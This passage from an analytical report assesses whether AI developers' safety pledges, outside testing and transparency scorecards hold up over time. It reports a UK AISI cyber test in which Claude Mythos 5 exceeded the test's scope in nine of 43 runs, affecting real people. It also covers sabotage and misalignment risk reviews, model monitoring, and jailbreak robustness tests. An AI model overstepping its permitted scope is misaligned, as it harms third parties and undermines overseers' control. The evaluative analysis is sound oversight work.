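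In most cases outsiders don't know enough to have a dispute, because they can't see what a company did. Anthropic says other companies have installed classifiers like its own. This could be its best evidence of influence on practice, since a working classifier is a change in what a company does, but Anthropic gives no names or dates. With those, an evaluator could ask each company when it began the work and why.

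The laws have not closed the gap between what companies write and what they do. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California, which Gallagher considers much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, also a separate document, covers California's law and the EU's AI Act. If a company puts its most demanding promises in a voluntary policy and more modest ones in the legal document, the law does little to stop it from weakening the voluntary policy. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a trivial amount for companies of this size.

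### The dispute over pausing alone

Anthropic defends version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) by arguing that the danger to society depends on all developers together. The company says that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

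Another argument is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a high threshold, because admitting it could have forced the company into ruinously expensive safeguards or a pause. Gallagher quotes Karnofsky as saying that the pressure was enormous, though Karnofsky does not believe it led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

Many critics think Anthropic broke a promise. In 2023 the company had presented the pause as the policy's most notable feature and stressed that it was acting unilaterally. The policy had an escape clause from the start, which defenders can cite, but Williams and Freund show that it originally applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, broadened the clause to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds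 without equivalent safeguards. The clause was also in a footnote. Many people thought the commitment was binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first and came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options:

- It could keep the promise and actually pause, which would mean falling behind.
- It could keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came, which would give it a reason to play down the risk that its own models added.
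- It could drop the promise openly and offer more transparency instead.

They prefer the last of these, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely. They also value the risk reports, especially because these cover models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They also argue that if the problem really is one of collective action, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

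Much of this disagreement is about spillover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic carries 20% of the weight in the industry average and that a pause would raise its own safety score by 50 points. If competitors took advantage and became 15 points less safe, the system effect would be

$$0.2 \times 50 - 0.8 \times 15 = -2 \text{ points.}$$

Anthropic assumes something like this in its argument. Williams and Freund point out that a pause could also have been a credible warning that led others to act. If competitors became 5 points safer as a result, the effect would be 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 5 = 14 points. Nobody has measured this spillover, because no frontier developer has paused under such a pledge while its competitors carried on.

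For the same reason, there is no direct evidence about whether Anthropic would have kept its promise once doing so put the company at a disadvantage. It withdrew the promise before it faced that choice, which suggests it would not have kept it.

Part of the promise remains, with conditions. The July 2026 version commits Anthropic to delaying development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong case that the risk is contained. It also promises a delay if every competitor with such a model has strong protections and Anthropic's are weaker. Since April 2026, the policy has also stated that Anthropic may consider pausing in other circumstances.

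### Did the weakening spread by imitation too?

Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If companies copied Anthropic's promises, they might also copy its withdrawal of them. An evaluator should be as careful about blaming Anthropic for any such weakening as about crediting it with the original spread of commitments.

Google DeepMind had already moved in this direction five months earlier, in its framework of September 2025. There the company argues that some safeguards have much less value to society unless all the relevant companies adopt them. The framework also allows it to consider competitors when deciding whether a release is acceptable. Google DeepMind reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if a similarly capable model with few safeguards is already public. Version 3.0 can't have caused this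 change, although Anthropic's broader escape clause of October 2024 might have.

METR could be the common source here too. Its 2023 page advised developers to keep the option to continue if others were rushing ahead, provided they said openly that they were continuing and that it was no longer safe. Competition could also have pushed both companies towards the same position without any copying. Zhu's study of framework revisions showed that weakening was common anyway.

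If other companies are imitating version 3.0, a company whose pause pledge had been stable for years might drop it soon after February 2026, repeat Anthropic's argument and divide its promises into company plans and industry recommendations. The companies that had borrowed most from Anthropic's original policy should also be the quickest to follow. If competition is the cause instead, pledges should weaken at about the same rate before and after February 2026, including at companies whose frameworks never resembled Anthropic's.

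Zhu's method would suit this well, with every change dated. The evidence so far is thin. Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" to its framework in April 2026, in an update to an earlier announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025). This does not look like an imitation of Anthropic's retreat.

The evaluator should also check whether other companies copy the risk reports and roadmaps that Anthropic offered in exchange for dropping its pause pledge, as Williams and Freund hope they will. If several companies drop their own pledges and start publishing such reports, version 3.0 probably influenced them, and outsiders will at least have learned more about the risks. If they only drop the pledges, it will be much harder to tell Anthropic's influence from ordinary commercial pressure.

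## Trials of outside testing and review: do they become normal practice?

When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally, it offered regular risk reports instead. The company writing such a report also wants to release the model, so the report is worth much more if outsiders have checked it. Since 2024, developers and governments have tried several kinds of outside testing and review, mostly as trials with willing companies. These trials amount to systemic change only if the checks continue afterwards and reach developers that did not take part.

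### Two rivals test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and both published the results in August. Anthropic wanted the exercise to help "establish production-ready best practices", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*.

OpenAI and Anthropic had modest access to each other's models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public interface, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its own models that would have interfered with the tests.

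OpenAI found that the Claude models followed an operator's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of difficult factual questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more things up. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that no model appeared seriously misaligned. In Anthropic's tests, o3 was the most robust of the OpenAI models, and the other three were more willing to help with misuse.

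OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions from these results, and its test of how models handle conflicting instructions shows why. OpenAI had asked people to attack particular models and record the conversations that worked, which it then replayed to Claude. It expected Claude to do well because attacks designed around one model's weaknesses often miss another's. If rivals routinely tested each other this way, every company could look safer on its competitor's tests than on its own.

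By the time the results came out, OpenAI had released GPT-5, which it said was much better on several of the same problems. But OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings largely matched its existing research priorities, so it would probably have worked on those problems anyway. The exercise could not have delayed the release of any of the six models, because they were all already on the market.

OpenAI hoped that the exercise would show the industry how to evaluate safety together. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that, more than a year later, Elon Musk was still calling for the main American developers and several Chinese ones to test each other's models before release, which suggests that the practice had not become routine.

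### Government testers

In November 2023, Britain and the United States each announced an institute for testing advanced AI, now called the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Developers work with them voluntarily. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published their findings.

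This kind of testing has changed products. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both described weaknesses in their safeguards that the institutes had found and the companies had then fixed. The companies chose which examples to describe, so these can't show how often a test leads to a fix.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a later British test in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses on its general-release models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

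AISI published a report on the incident on 4 August 2026. Anthropic's assessment and another AISI report followed 80 days later. One clear result is that AISI, the tester, has since stopped enabling internet access by default in its cyber tests.

AISI published something embarrassing to both itself and the company, which is a good sign. But the incident also shows that outside testing can have harmful spillovers, and an evaluator who only counted completed tests would have recorded this test as a success.

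### Singapore's pilot for firms that use AI

Many failures happen in the products that other firms build on a frontier model, where neither of these trials would find them. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot tested such products by pairing organisations that were deploying generative AI with specialist testing firms. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, launched the pilot in February 2025 with its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation.

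AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a trial in which the application had to be in use or about to go into use, and the tester had to come from a different organisation. Testers examined the whole application, not just the underlying model, because the same model can be acceptable in one setting and unsafe in another. For example, invented facts may be far less acceptable in a healthcare tool than in a company's internal helpdesk.

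At least 33 companies from ten industries took part, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable*. The organisers published 17 case studies on 29 May 2025, less than four months after the launch. One lesson was that testing needed human experts at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results, according to Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB). IMDA (2025) used the lessons to draft a "starter kit" of voluntary testing guidelines for other businesses.

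The pilot produced guidelines and case studies, but its larger aim, according to MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*, was to help the market for outside AI testing grow. To measure that growth, an evaluator would count how many of the deploying firms later bought another test with their own money, and how many similar firms outside the pilot bought their first. Firms that already trusted their product may have been the most eager to join, so repeat purchases among participants would probably overstate demand elsewhere.

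### What METR saw in Anthropic's risk reports

An outsider can also review a company's argument that its models are safe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that Anthropic's own models might act against the company. Anthropic produced it as practice for duties that its scaling policy might later impose. METR (2025) reviewed the report with access to an unredacted copy, a draft of Anthropic's internal critique and other private evidence, including interviews with key staff.

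More reviews followed. In March 2026, METR (2026) published its review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6. It had examined a February version and another it received in March, and it expected Anthropic to update the public text to resemble the March version. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concerned the risk from models that automate research. METR did not think the report adequately supported Anthropic's conclusion that this risk was very low.

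The next report covered Anthropic's models as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the claim that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misaligned behaviour. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

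If limited capability kept the risk low, the low risk is not good evidence that the safeguards were effective, because it would have been low even with much weaker ones. The next model might be more capable without having better safeguards. Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

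They had read the internal version of the report, and examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. When the White House commitments were scored, the main worry was that companies might do more than they publish. Here the public evidence made a company's practice look better than it was, so an evaluator can't correct a score based on public documents by assuming that it is always too low.

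Anthropic had the right to veto or redact this review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after seeing its comments. On 15 October, five days before the review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced new terms that would give METR staff access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that six of them had moved into Anthropic's offices and could publish without a veto. Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

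Anthropic soon used that right to redact. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covered how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. So METR had gained access and no longer faced a possible veto, but readers could check less of the evidence than they might have expected.

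Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes one difference between the public and private texts. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public wording was consistent with that figure but gave readers little idea of how close it was to two.

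METR agreed in a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

METR listed the kinds of important evidence that it could and could not discuss, which at least shows readers where the gaps are. Reviewers could also say, without revealing secrets, whether the private evidence made them more or less confident in each of a company's main claims than the public evidence alone did. A later evaluator could then see which public claims tend to be too favourable.

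### Measuring whether a trial has become routine

Six measures would help to separate a lasting practice from a series of one-off events:

1. The share of major releases that outsiders tested. The evaluator should define "major" in advance, or companies may leave out awkward models.
2. Days of access before release. The shortest period is as important as the average, because a company under pressure will cut the testing time for the launch that it is most anxious to make.
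3. Whether testers may publish without approval. A right to veto a report is different from a right to redact it, and testers should at least be free to disclose that a company has removed something.
4. Whether a result has ever delayed or changed a release. One dated example is better evidence than a general promise to take findings seriously.
5. Who pays. A tester that depends on the company for its income has more to lose from a critical report.
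6. Whether testing continues after the first sponsors leave. The sponsor may be a government, a charity or an enthusiastic executive.

The overall share of releases tested can hide a large gap between developers. In an invented example, five developers make 20 major releases in a year, and outsiders test 12 of them (60%). Two developers who are willing to have their releases tested make 12 of the 20, and outsiders test 11 of those (92%). The other three developers make eight, and outsiders test one (13%). Testing is therefore routine at two companies and rare at the rest.

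The first measure also misses models that a company uses only internally. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes METR's pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR (2026) later argued that assessing a whole company at regular intervals is a much more promising way to find misalignment risks than assessing one model when it goes on sale. An evaluator could therefore also record the number of months since each developer's last company-wide assessment.

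The table applies some of the measures to models from the trials described above. "Unknown" marks a question to put to the developer or the tester and does not mean "no".

| Model | Outsiders involved | Access before release | Publication | Effect on the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 (2024) | British and American institutes | Yes, number of days unknown | Institutes published; approval terms unknown | Unknown |
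| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (2025) | OpenAI, in the joint exercise | No, tested after release | OpenAI published; approval terms unknown | None, already released |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Anthropic, in the joint exercise | No, tested after release | Anthropic published; approval terms unknown | None, already released |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | METR, reviewing a risk report | Unknown | METR published; approval terms unknown | Unknown |
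| Claude Mythos 5 (2026) | AISI, testing cyber abilities | Unknown | AISI published; approval terms unknown | Unknown |

Developers could make such a table much easier to fill in by adding a standard entry to each system card, the document where a company describes a model's tests and limits. The entry would list the testers' names, the dates of their access, whether they could publish their findings, and anything the company changed in response.

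On the last measure, METR's reviews at Anthropic have the best record of these trials. METR has repeated them for just over a year, and its access has grown. But they involve only one reviewer and one unusually willing company. The four-company assessment is better evidence that outside review is spreading, and will be stronger evidence if the other three companies agree to a second round.

### Why outside testing is hard to expand

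Few people can do this work. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, puts METR's staff at about 35 and argues that they could not even record what a company with thousands of employees is doing. Placing six people at each of the six companies that signed the September 2026 accord would take 36, roughly METR's whole staff. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face and others. More organisations would help, but they would need skill as well as access. EconoTimes reported that Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, also stressed expertise and tests that others can repeat.

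Hiring is less able to solve the problem of secrecy. Anthropic points out that some of the relevant information could help malicious people and that some, such as how it trains its models, is commercially sensitive. These are real reasons to keep material private, but a company can also use them to hide an embarrassing result, and outsiders often can't tell the difference. If reviewers see everything but publish only their conclusions, readers have to trust the reviewers instead of the company.

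Gyges openly distrusts outside reviewers such as METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. It refuses cash from the developers but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding, through other organisations, to donors who have invested in Anthropic. The most serious practical objection may be that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

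These ties haven't stopped METR from criticising the company. In its reviews, METR found one of Anthropic's arguments inadequately supported and another far from adequate for ruling out misalignment. But a critical review harms Anthropic much less than a delayed launch would, and METR has no power to order a delay, so its reviews can be honest and still be a weak check on the company.

Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the new terms, which removed the veto but left the company free to withdraw access. A contract guaranteeing access for several years would answer part of the objection, and so would funding from a source that no developer controls.

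Cost matters more as testing spreads. Someone has to pay for the testers, their use of the models and the time of the employees who answer their questions. Shared tools would reduce some of these costs. OpenAI found the joint exercise fairly straightforward to run and thought that standard testing software would make the next one easier. But the savings may be limited, because testers in the Singapore pilot still needed experts to decide what to test and what the results meant.

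For a developer in a close race, the largest cost may be the wait, since rivals that skip the tests can launch first.

### A standards body for the industry

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led body to set standards for testing advanced AI. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. Rubio-Licht, citing CNN, reported that by September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test models before deployment.

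Hassabis argued that AI is advancing so fast that testing has to be "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous". An industry body might achieve this better than a law that lists particular tests. It could also ease several of the obstacles above. Members could pool the few qualified testers and share the cost. If every member had to wait for the same tests, a careful company would fall less far behind its rivals. Outsiders could compare the results more easily, because companies would no longer choose their own tests and testers.

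An AI body might lack FINRA's legal backing. The law generally requires brokers who deal with the American public to belong to FINRA. A federal regulator supervises FINRA, which can fine or expel its members. Without these features, an AI body would look more like Responsible Care, and antitrust law could make its members just as reluctant to punish one another.

Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find problems but "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". These tools include measurement standards, ways to tell the right people outside the company about a failed check, and a duty to fix what the testers find. Bogen warned that testing could become a box-ticking exercise if responsibilities are not clearly divided. Compulsory audits of chemical plants had no measurable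 effect on emissions, which supports this warning.

Rubio-Licht adds that a body needs enough power to make a company fix an unsafe model or withhold it, which would normally require government help. The Trump administration had shown little belief in the risks the companies warned about. Chinese developers might also refuse to take part. A body of only American companies could still improve a large part of the industry, but its members would keep complaining that the rules helped their foreign competitors.

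The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives that OpenAI supports, would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators in their development work. If it passed, the share of releases tested would probably jump because of the law, but the voluntary trials might still deserve some credit. Someone assessing the trials could check whether the drafters borrowed their access terms, or whether companies stopped opposing outside evaluators after working with some.

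A high pass rate could mean that a standards body's members were careful or that its tests were easy. The best evidence would come from a case where a founding member's model failed shortly before an important launch. An evaluator would want to know whether the company delayed the launch, whether the public learned of the failure, and whether the body applied the same standard to the next model.

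## Repeated scorecards: does voluntary openness last?

A company that delays one launch after a failed test might not delay the next, especially once fewer people are watching. Lapses in openness can be even harder to notice, because each new model needs new disclosures. In 2024 the Israeli developer AI21 Labs published how much text it had used to train its main model and how much energy the training took. It published neither figure for the model that researchers examined a year later. Someone who checked only in 2024 would have counted AI21's disclosures as a success.

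The scores for the White House signatories cover a single date, so they can't show whether a practice lasted. Two other groups have scored AI developers repeatedly. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, most recently in December 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026.

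### Three editions of the transparency index

A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which other products can be built. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scores developers on what they disclose about their flagship models, giving one point for each of 100 yes-or-no indicators they satisfy. The indicators cover the data, labour and computing power behind the model, the model itself, and how people use it. The researchers also wanted the index to change the behaviour it measured by encouraging companies to disclose more.

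| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Indicators | 100 | The same 100 | 100, of which 9 were unchanged |
| Evidence | Researchers searched public sources | Developers wrote reports | Seven developers wrote reports; researchers compiled the other six |
| Mean score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

The second edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), kept the indicators but asked developers to report on each one themselves. In these reports, developers disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to the mean score. Without that information the mean would have been about 44, so roughly two-thirds of the 21-point rise came from what companies disclosed when the researchers asked.

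The public still gained from that information. For example, the developers AI21 and Writer disclosed for the first time the carbon emissions from training their models. But gains that depend on companies answering a request can disappear when they stop answering. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to write a report in 2024, but only 30% agreed in 2025.

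### How much of the fall was real?

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the third edition. The mean score had fallen by 17 points, but the companies, indicators and sources of evidence had also changed.

The simplest correction is to compare only companies that appear in both editions. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, report enough detail to do this for nine companies, six of which were also in the first edition:

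| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |

These nine averaged 55.3 in 2024 and 49.2 in 2025, a fall of 6.1 points. The rest of the fall came from changes in who was on the list. Five developers with an average of 62.6 dropped out, which lowered the 2024 mean from 57.9 to 55.3. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged only 21.5 and pulled the 2025 mean down from 49.2 to 40.7. In points, the whole change is

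$$\underbrace{-2.6}_{\text{five leave}}\;\underbrace{-\,6.1}_{\text{same nine}}\;\underbrace{-\,8.5}_{\text{four join}} = -17.2.$$

So nearly two-thirds of the headline decline does not reflect any company becoming less open. The newcomers may have been just as secretive in 2024, when they were not scored.

It also matters who wrote the reports. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers had to compile the 2025 ones. The other seven companies wrote their own in both years, and their average score fell only slightly, from 56.0 to 54.1, because large gains at IBM and Writer largely offset losses at the other five.

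The two-point fall in openness probably understates the decline, because it covers only companies that kept writing reports and leaves out the ones most likely to have lost interest. At least four companies stopped: Anthropic, Mistral, Microsoft and Stability AI. Microsoft wrote a report in 2024 but declined to in 2025, and Stability AI, which had also written one, didn't reply. Anthropic did go through its scores with the researchers, so it had not withdrawn completely. One of the companies that declined told the researchers that its team was too busy.

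The drop in participation is probably the clearest sign in the index that voluntary openness fades. It also affects the scores. In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 and the others 25, partly because a company can reveal things that no outsider could find, and partly because secretive companies are less likely to write a report. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators that writing a report should not affect, because they depend on something already public, such as a model's terms of use. Companies that wrote reports still did better, scoring 4.6 out of 6 against 3.5, but this gap was much smaller than the overall one.

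### When the questions change too

Even the 6.1-point fall among the same nine companies doesn't come from a like-for-like comparison, because only 9 of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition were unchanged. Another 36 were adapted from older ones, and 55 were new.

Many of the changes made points harder to earn. Under the old index, a company earned a point for clearly describing several things its model could do. Under the new one, it must say which abilities it specifically trained the model to have, so a company that published the same description in both years would lose the point. Other changes made points easier to earn, such as requiring companies to list only their five largest sources of data instead of all of them.

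The fairest test would use only the nine companies and the nine unchanged indicators, which gives 81 pairs to compare. Wan and colleagues looked at how disclosures had changed on those indicators, but described what they found through examples and did not publish a total. Some of their examples of lost information can't be explained by stricter questions:

- OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power, and no longer named one.
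- Meta had disclosed that it used 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. For its newer model it named the type of chip but not the number.
- Mistral's flagship in 2024 was an open-weight model, and its flagship in 2025 was closed.

These examples show that some companies became less open about some things. They don't show the balance of gains and losses, because the researchers picked them to illustrate losses. The companies' reports are public, so someone else could count all 81 pairs.

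An index needs updating because its questions become outdated and companies learn which answers score well, but changing it a lot makes it impossible to measure a trend. A reasonable compromise would be to keep perhaps 30 indicators fixed for several years and, whenever the others change, to score one year's evidence under both the old and new rules. If a company scored 50 under the old rules and 42 under the new ones for the same year, the evaluator would know that 8 points of any apparent decline came from the change in rules.

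With those limits in mind, some of the improvement seems to have lasted. The six companies scored in all three editions averaged 36, then 54, then 43, so they kept about 7 of the 18 points they had gained, though the last test was probably harder. AI21 and Amazon remained far above their 2023 scores, while Meta and OpenAI, which had started as the most open of the six, fell below theirs.

There is less evidence that openness spread. The three highest scorers in 2025 were IBM, Writer and AI21, which mainly sell to other businesses and are not frontier developers. IBM put the total cost of its flagship model at $10 million. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta scored between 31 and 46, and xAI scored 14. All 13 companies published their terms of use and a log of changes, which customers need anyway. None disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, although a large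 overlap can make a model look more capable than it is.

### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers safety practices more broadly. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public sources and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score, where an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0.

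| Company | Score | Grade | Grade in winter 2025 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | No |

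This series is easier to compare over time than Stanford's. The institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, on major safety incidents and military use. Eight of the nine companies were in both editions, and most of the reviewers were the same.

Letter grades can exaggerate small changes, though. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02. If five reviewers graded each area, OpenAI would have kept its old grade if two of them had graded it one step higher in a single area. The falls at xAI and DeepSeek are much larger. A D starts at 1.0, so xAI must have lost at least 0.35 points and DeepSeek at least 0.53.

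Overall grades can also hide important changes. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases citing what competitors might do. One of the reviewers' comments was that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept their overall grades, and Meta's rose. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) noted that Anthropic had scored highest, while Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) put the retreat in its headline. An evaluator should therefore track individual promises as well as overall grades, as Zhu did with the text of the frameworks.

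Anthropic's lead over xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai grew between the index's two editions, even if the earlier gaps were as large as the letter grades allow. This is discouraging, because we would expect these gaps to shrink if good practice were spreading from the leaders to the rest. Meta is the exception, as it published a more detailed safety framework and moved from sixth place to fourth.

### Can outsiders trust the grades?

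The Future of Life Institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential and publishes only averages, so a score of 2.0 could mean that everyone gave a C, or that half gave an A and half an F. Reviewers also decide how much weight to give each indicator within an area. Confidentiality may make them more willing to be harsh about companies they might work with later. The institute could keep that benefit and still publish the range of grades for each area without naming reviewers.

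Another reason for caution is that the institute campaigns for governments and companies to take extreme risks from AI more seriously, and it also chooses the indicators and the reviewers. One indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. A company could oppose that policy and still run careful tests. But this is only one of ten indicators in one of six areas, so it can't account for much of the difference between a C+ and an F.

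The institute responds to such concerns by saying that its panel is independent. It selected the members for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. It also publishes the evidence it gave the panel, so critics can check whether a grade seems fair. It acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements, and that giving experts discretion makes consistent grading harder.

If the panel is always half a grade too harsh, the grades are wrong but the change from one edition to the next is still correct. The bigger danger is that reviewers' standards change between editions. By June 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, so a reviewer might reasonably have graded the same safety practice more harshly than in 2025. A lower grade would then mean that a company had failed to keep up with the risk, which is useful to know, but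 not that it had abandoned any of its safety practices. The institute could test for this by asking reviewers to regrade a few evidence sheets from an earlier edition, with the dates and company names removed.

A missing survey response is harder to interpret. The five companies that answered all ranked above the four that didn't. Safer companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may raise grades by filling gaps in the public evidence. Taking part is also one of the indicators. xAI answered for earlier editions but not this one, so its fall may partly reflect missing evidence and partly worse practice. Z.ai answered and was still marked down, so answering doesn't guarantee a good grade.

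To limit this problem, the Future of Life Institute applied the same search rules to every company. It admits that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume companies' official reports are true.

Stanford's index has different weaknesses. Its yes-or-no scoring leaves less to judgement, and in 2025 the two scorers agreed on 89% of their decisions before discussing the rest. But companies can argue for more points. Their replies raised the 2025 scores by almost 10 points on average, and AI21's by 19, so a company with staff to spare for this has an advantage. The Stanford centre that houses the index also has partnerships with Google and with IBM, whose score of 95 is the highest in the index's history. Wan and colleagues disclose the partnerships and state that they did not affect the scoring. The reports and the reasons for each point are public, so sceptics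 can check IBM's score, which they cannot do for an individual reviewer's grade in the safety index.

### Disclosure, safety and playing to the indicators

Stanford's index scores disclosure and doesn't try to test how safe a model is, so a company could score 100 by describing a dangerous model in full. The safety index includes some test results, but most of its evidence concerns what companies publish about their policies and tests.

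*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a July 2026 test in which the research organisation FAR.AI tried to get round the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions, to measure what it would cost an attacker to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but getting past the safeguards of either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. Google DeepMind had scored close to OpenAI and far above xAI in the safety index published that same month, yet in this test its Gemini model did poorly alongside xAI's Grok. A single test of one kind of safeguard can't replace a broad assessment, but it can reveal a weakness that isn't apparent from a well-written policy.

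Companies also learn what earns points. In 2025, Wan and colleagues gave an example of a good answer for each indicator, and almost all of IBM's answers followed the examples' format. This can be fine if an indicator covers something worth knowing, such as what a model cost to build, because a company that works towards it is doing what the index was designed to encourage. IBM satisfied six indicators that no other company did.

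A rising score is less informative when points are easy to earn. In 2024 the average score for transparency about data workers, the people who write and label training data, rose from 17% to 50%. Bommasani and colleagues found that much of this increase came from developers stating that they used no outside workers. The average among the other 11 developers was 36%. The statements were useful, but they gave no information about how anyone treated the workers other developers used.

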